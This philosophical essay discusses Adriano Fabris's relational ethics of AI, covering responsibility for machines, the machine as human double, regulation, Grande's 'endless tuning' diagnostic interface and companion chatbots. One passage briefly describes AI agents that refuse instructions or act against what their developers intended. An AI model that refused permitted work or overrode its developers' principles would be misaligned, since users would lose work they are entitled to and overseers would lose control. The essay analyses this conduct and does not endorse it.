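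Fabris had already defended a wider kind of responsibility in the 2018 book. *Etica per le tecnologie dell'informazione e della comunicazione*, a review in the Jesuit journal *La Civiltà Cattolica*, quotes a passage in which he holds people responsible for the environment they act in, even if it does not depend on them and they cannot fully control it. The reviewer calls this a *retroazione*, a conscious decision to take charge of something one did not cause, and says that machines cannot perform it.

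People sometimes make that decision. A new headmistress may learn that teachers at her school beat children in the 1970s, before she was born. She can take responsibility by opening the files, meeting the former pupils and paying for their treatment. This makes sense even though she had no control over the past, because she has some control over what happens next. If she could not open the files or spend money, taking responsibility would be little more than a gesture.

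A great deal therefore depends on how much control Fabris thinks we have lost. His stronger statements rest on the historical claim that once people have thought of a technical possibility they manage to realise it, and that no code or signed declaration can then block its further development. If he were right, standing in for machines would often be an empty gesture, like the headmistress's. But the claim is too sweeping, because after governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, industry largely stopped making the refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer.

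Elsewhere in the paper, Fabris is more careful. He allows that people can guide a machine's action through the principles they build into it, and says only that its autonomy cannot be reduced to *full* human control. Volpe observes that with self-driving cars, human control is absent in the critical situation but has moved to the ethical regulation of the machine. Similarly, no one at the ambulance service controls each dispatch, but people set the goal and can switch the system off. This weaker claim lets Fabris consistently hold people responsible, but he must then drop the claim that control is beyond recovery.

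### Could a machine answer for itself?

Fabris also seems undecided about whether machines can be responsible for their actions. He writes that because machines can make "choices", we must recognise in them a sort of autonomy, a kind of unpredictability and a prospect of assuming responsibility for the consequences of their actions. Two pages later he says that we cannot ascribe precise responsibility to them.

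The two passages are consistent if "prospect" means a future possibility. Fabris limits his description of machines to "the current state of their development", and he denies them responsibility because they cannot reflect on their principles. If they became able to, his reason for denying it would no longer hold. Until then, his account does not fully justify the phrase "moral agent". We can call the decision to send no ambulance unjust, but we have no reason to call the system guilty.

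Fabris has kept the phrase in *Etica e intelligenza artificiale*, his slides for a May 2026 conference of the Italian research network GARR. He says there that AI systems act with some autonomy and can "therefore" count as moral subjects. If Funk and Coeckelbergh are right about the two uses of "autonomy", this conclusion does not follow, because it infers a moral status from a technical description. Fabris doesn't return in the slides to the contrast between self-correction and rejecting a framework, although AI systems have changed a good deal since he drew it.

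Many AI agents are now language models that carry out a long series of steps, using the tools and pursuing the goal that people give them. Such an agent can drop a failing plan and try another. If someone describes the ambulance case to it, it can argue that the average is an unfair measure and propose a maximum wait instead. It may also refuse an instruction. Fabris's description of machines as capable only of self-correction does not fit this behaviour well.

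An AI system's ability to criticise or reject principles does not show that it has full autonomy. It can criticise a principle in words and still act on it. An agent that refuses a user's request is often applying principles its developers trained into it, so it rejects one framework on the basis of another that it did not choose. Systems also sometimes behave in ways their developers never intended, and it is hard to say when this amounts to rejecting the developers' principles and when it is just a fault in the training.

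Humans differ from machines less here than Fabris suggests. A woman who leaves her church because of how it treats her gay son may be acting on the charity she learned there, and she didn't choose that moral framework any more than a machine chooses its own. But nobody else has the right to decide whether her change of mind will last, whereas an AI system's developers decide whether its criticism of a principle will affect the next version. The remaining difference is therefore partly one of authority, because people have kept the power to set the machine's standards. That power gives them a good reason to answer for what the machine does. The reason would still hold if machines became much better at questioning their principles, and would weaken only if people gave that power away.

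## How Fabris judges relations between people and machines

Fabris thinks our relations with machines go wrong when we treat a machine as our double. A sound relation needs two terms that resemble each other in some ways and differ in others, and a double would not differ from us. He ends his most recent lecture on AI by asking whether we want machines beside us or in our place.

### The machine as double

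The mistake starts with ordinary language, when we say that a machine "chooses" or shows "empathy" because qualifying the words every time would be tedious. Fabris (2017), in *Pour une éthique de la mimesis à l'époque des technologies numériques*, traces the habit partly to psychology, citing a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel which showed that people readily see intentions in the movements of objects. He also blames cybernetics, the post-war science of communication and control, for putting animals and machines on the same level. If people and machines have the same structure, it makes no sense to ask which imitates the other.

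In practice, he says, the imitation runs both ways, as if we could walk through a mirror like Lewis Carroll's Alice. Engineers first make machines in our image and adapt them to us, because user-friendly devices are easier to sell. Then the machine seems more perfect than we are, and people start to adapt themselves to its standard procedures. For example, a call-centre worker whose manager marks her down for leaving the script is learning to talk like the software that may later do her job.

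In *Etica delle macchine*, Fabris describes two dangers in comparing people with machines. If we think machines are like us, we turn them into competitors and fear they will take away what we are. If we notice that they are faster and more efficient, we come to see ourselves as "imperfect automata", a phrase he takes from Descartes. We are then ready to give up our humanity for something posthuman, or to accept what the sixteenth-century writer Étienne de La Boétie called "voluntary servitude", the obedience that keeps a tyrant in power. Fabris also adapts Ludwig Feuerbach's theory that people project their own best qualities onto God, and thinks we now project them onto machines.

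Fabris's account of submission to machines is more convincing than his account of fear. Handloom weavers never thought the power loom resembled them, but they feared it because it made cloth more cheaply. A translator can fear a language model because it translates more cheaply. Speaking about machines more carefully might lead fewer people to worship them, but the translator would still lose clients.

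Fabris takes the "uncanny valley" as evidence that imitation produces rejection when people push it towards complete identity. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori, who proposed the uncanny valley in 1970, suggested that we warm to a robot as it becomes more humanlike, but that our liking drops sharply when it is almost but not quite human. In his 2026 slides for the GARR conference, Fabris adds that we swing between trust and fear in our dealings with machines.

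Mori, however, was writing about robots with bodies, and a chatbot has no face that could look not quite human. In his 2021 lecture slides, Fabris reports a survey in which 37% of respondents wanted a romance with Alexa, Siri or Cortana. It isn't clear exactly what the respondents meant, but they don't seem to have felt revulsion. We probably can't rely on unease to warn us when a machine that only talks has become too much like a person.

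Fabris's remedy is to restore the difference between people and machines. He argues that we need to understand both the affinities that make a relation with machines possible and the differences without which there would be nothing to relate. He concludes the 2021 slides by saying that we should conceive of machines as machines and human beings as human beings. In the 2017 essay, he gives this apparent tautology some content by locating the difference in our ability to step back from a rule and judge it.

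### Three kinds of ethics and one choice

The dialogue *Per un'etica dell'intelligenza artificiale nei sistemi socio-tecnologici* (Ambriola and Fabris, 2024) divides the ethics of artificial agents into three forms. In the 2026 slides, Fabris sets out three models, each with a practical problem. The first is ethics built into the software, where the problem is how to train machines. The second concerns how people and artificial agents interact, and the task is to educate people. The third covers people, artificial entities and the environment together, and it requires universal principles that everyone can share.

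A city that uses software to allocate its council flats would need all three. Its engineers should make sure that the program doesn't mark applicants down for having foreign surnames. Its housing officers have to learn when to overrule the program, which is hard when they are short of time and have many cases left. And somebody must decide what the city owes to people on the waiting list, to the neighbourhoods where it houses them, and to people who live beside the data centre. Training the program perfectly would not settle that last question, because the answer depends on what people in the city are prepared to share. Fabris says that a universally shared ethics for AI is possible, but he doesn't argue for this in the slides.

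Fabris closes with what he calls the fundamental choice for human intelligence, whether to be *affiancati* (flanked by machines) or *sostituiti* (replaced by them). This leaves out what the machine would be replacing. On Fabris's own principles, it should matter less whether a machine takes over a task than whether it takes over a relation that people had through the task. Few people regret that a dishwasher has replaced them at the sink, but two sisters who did all their talking there may have lost something, which they could get back by going for a walk. Relations can also be lost when nobody is replaced, since a bank could keep every employee and still arrange the work so that no customer ever spoke to one.

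### What rules can do

In the same slides Fabris rejects deregulation and says regulation is indispensable and should take the form of professional codes and ethical principles. This is in some tension with the claim in his 2022 paper that codes cannot stop a technology. In that paper he also criticised the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. He called them well-meaning but inadequate, arguing that they based the regulation of artificial agents on human needs and limits. In 2026 he took his opening definition of AI from the same guidelines.

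The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. Speed limits changed how people drove without stopping the development of the car. In 2026 Fabris asks for rules that help us to "orient ourselves" in our choices.

Still, some choices require a prohibition. Orientation may not be enough, for example, if a regulator finds that a product isolates the children who use it. In his April 2021 talk on digital environments, Fabris said that his ethical criterion allows us to exclude actions that violate it and, if necessary, to block them. This position fits the 2026 slides much better than the pessimism of 2022.

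In *Towards a Relational Ethics in AI*, Fabris, Dadà and Grande (2024) examine codes and regulatory documents from around the world. They find principles of transparency, responsibility and privacy, but no principle about relations, which they consider essential.

The gap exists in at least some cases. A benefits office might replace its counter staff with a chatbot that explains every decision, protects personal data and has a named official responsible for it. The office would satisfy all three principles, but a confused claimant would still have nobody to talk to. The criticism is a little harsh on the European guidelines, which warn that AI could affect people's social relationships and attachments. But they treat this as an effect to monitor, which is weaker than a principle that designers have to satisfy from the start.

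### Endless tuning

Besides adding a principle to the list, Fabris and colleagues proposed a design method, "endless tuning", meant to put a relational principle into practice. Grande later turned the method into working software, and *The Endless Tuning* (Grande, 2025) describes the procedure and three small tests.

A radiologist is looking for pneumonia in a chest X-ray. Most diagnostic software would simply give her its answer, but with this program she first records her own impression and can write notes. The program then shows her a coloured map of the parts of the image that most influenced the model, without revealing the model's conclusion. Next she sees the three most similar X-rays from the training data, with labels from human experts. Only then does she see the model's answer and its degree of confidence. She makes the decision, and the program saves it as a new example. When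 there are enough examples, the developer uses them to retrain the model.

Grande wants to prevent automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine recommends. A doctor who has already committed to a view can compare it with the machine's. He changed the original order after informal trials in which users skipped the similar cases and relied too quickly on the coloured maps. He also cites *RelAzione* for the idea of an "aporetic" beginning, one that is never quite a beginning. The doctor's first impression comes after other people have collected the images, labelled them and trained the model, so she joins a relation that already exists.

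Grande tested a prototype for each of three decisions, with one expert and one session apiece. The sessions lasted between 20 and 40 minutes.

| Decision | Training data | Model's accuracy | Expert | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to grant a loan | 18,000 applications | about 83% | Bank director, 30 years in banking | 4 |
| Style of an artwork | about 27,500 images | about 65% | Professor of aesthetics, 20 years' experience | 4 |
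| Whether an X-ray shows pneumonia | 2,500 X-rays | about 95% | Radiologist, 27 years' experience | Declined to score |

None of the experts felt replaced. The bank director said that the decision "felt more mine than the machine's", and he abstained because the application gave no figure for rent. The professor, who was looking at a painting of Saint Francis by Zurbarán, objected that the maps picked out details and missed the lighting of the whole body. The model correctly classified the X-ray with 80% confidence, but the radiologist called its maps "completely inaccurate". Someone who had seen only the correct answer might have trusted the model more than it deserved.

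These anecdotes are encouraging, but Grande concedes that his approach may lack scientific validity. He replies that ethics is hard to measure. I agree, but automation bias can be measured by giving people wrong recommendations and counting how often they follow them. Grande had no comparison group that saw the model's answer first. He was also in the room, and once corrected the bank director's misreading of a number. More importantly, none of the three experts disagreed with the model's answer, so nobody faced the situation the design is for, in which the machine is persuasive but wrong. The experts' feelings are also a poor guide to whether the design works. In a 2021 experiment that Grande cites, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced their overreliance on AI.

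Grande also did not test the "endless" part. One session yields one new example, so he could only demonstrate the retraining to the experts. Retraining could undermine the relation it is supposed to improve. Grande told the bank director that the system would gradually adapt to the director's style. If the director is too hard on young applicants, the model might after a few years become what Fabris calls a double. It would produce the same judgments as the director, and he would take them as confirmation of his own.

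Grande reduces this danger by mixing the user's decisions with older cases that other people labelled. He also suggests that doctors in the same hospital could train a model together. That seems the better safeguard, because a radiologist would then see her colleagues' disagreements in the model's suggestions and might discuss them in person. In his doctoral dissertation, *The Endless Tuning* (2026), Grande subtitles the project *Human Beings and Artificial Intelligence as Each Other's Mirror*. Fabris had used the mirror as an image of what goes wrong, so whether Grande's system avoids that problem depends largely on how much it shows users of other people's judgments.

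The method has another use, which Grande didn't need the experts to establish. The software keeps a permanent log that only the authorities can open. If someone were harmed, a judge could use it to replay the session. She might find that the doctor's notes were hasty, that the interface designer chose colours that hid moderately important areas, or that the developer offered too few similar cases. She might also find that everything pointed to the wrong answer and nobody was careless. Such a replay would help identify which people should answer for a machine's mistake, a question Fabris leaves open.

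The procedure suits a single decision with a short list of possible answers. It is less clear how it would work when someone gives an AI agent a programming job that takes thousands of steps, because that person could write down a first impression of the job but hardly of every step.

### Gunkel, Coeckelbergh and the standing of robots

The philosophers David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh use relations to answer a different question. They ask what moral standing robots have, that is, whether we owe them anything for their own sake. *Not Relational Enough?* (Puzio, 2024) summarises their case against the usual approach, which is to look for a property such as consciousness. Philosophers don't agree on what consciousness is, and even if they did, we could not be sure of detecting this inner state in anybody else. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh therefore start from the relationships that people form.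 For example, owners of AIBO, a robotic dog, held funerals when their dogs broke down and there were no more spare parts.

Fabris is less interested in what we owe robots than in how they act, who is responsible for them and how they affect the relations around them. He also relies on the ability to reflect on one's own principles, a property Gunkel would not want to rely on. Puzio thinks even Gunkel and Coeckelbergh rely too much on human properties, a criticism that would apply more strongly to Fabris.

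In *Thinking unwise*, Barrow objects that Gunkel's approach cannot guide action. If a robot's standing depends on each person's relationship with it, a family that loves its home robot has a reason to treat it well, but a stranger does not. Barrow asks on what grounds the family could condemn a stranger who mistreated it. When two people relate to the same robot in conflicting ways, the theory provides no basis for deciding who is right.

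The objection largely fails against Fabris, because he addresses one criterion to everybody. In the April 2021 talk, he states it as an imperative to act in ways that can promote and extend new relations instead of blocking them. A plumber who kicks the family's robot damages his relations with the family, so Fabris can condemn the kick without deciding what the robot is. But this explanation works only as long as somebody cares about the robot. If a robot could suffer, kicking it would be wrong even on a rubbish tip with nobody watching, and Fabris would have to discuss the robot's nature to explain why.

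Barrow also complains that Gunkel accuses other philosophers of making humans "judge and jury" and then leaves the judging to humans himself. This complaint fits Fabris better, because he wrote in 2022 that we can no longer keep the human being at the centre, and then gave human beings the whole task of taking responsibility. Fabris can reasonably answer that the only ones who can take responsibility need not be the only ones who matter, as is the case with parents and their baby.

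### A companion that talks

Fabris does not apply his criterion to companion chatbots in these works, so the following example is not his. A student moves to a city where she knows nobody and talks to a chatbot every evening. She might use it to practise what she will say to a girl in her seminar, and she and the girl become friends. Or she might find the chatbot so much easier to talk to than the girl that she stops going to the seminar. The same software helps her form a relation with someone else in the first case and takes that person's place in the second.

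Some machines seem to help in the first way. Puzio, citing the robot ethicist Kate Darling, reports that some people with autism who had not spoken to their therapists after years of sessions began to interact with robots. A therapist in the room could build on that, but whether she does depends on the therapy as much as on the robot.

Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues tested chatbots more directly in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week randomised experiment with 981 people. They varied whether the chatbot used text or one of two voices, and whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or open-ended. They also measured how much participants socialised with other people, which is close to what we need to know to apply Fabris's criterion. Participants who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, depended on it more and socialised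 less, whichever version they used. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but tended to make them less dependent.

The finding about heavy use is worrying, but it doesn't show that the chatbot caused the loneliness. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot but not the time people spent with it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The experiment also can't show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot, because everyone in it used one. The evidence gives designers good reason to watch for heavy use, but it offers little support for the claim that companion chatbots are bad for everybody.

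Better evidence would not fix a problem in Fabris's criterion. In the April 2021 talk, he includes links between people and artificial entities in the network of relations he wants us to extend. Taken literally, this would let the student satisfy his imperative by downloading four more companions. He can avoid this by returning to his demand that a relation preserve the difference between its terms. A chatbot that agrees with whatever she says about her mother offers her very little that differs from herself. By that standard, it is a poor companion even if she sees friends every night, and a chatbot that sometimes told her she was being unfair would be a better one.

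The hardest case is someone who has no other company to lose. A bedridden man of ninety who has outlived his friends may enjoy talking to a chatbot about the football of his youth. The chatbot replaces nobody, and it would be harsh to call the relation bad because it doesn't lead to others. But if the council then cancelled his weekly visits from a volunteer because he now had company, it would be using the chatbot to replace her.
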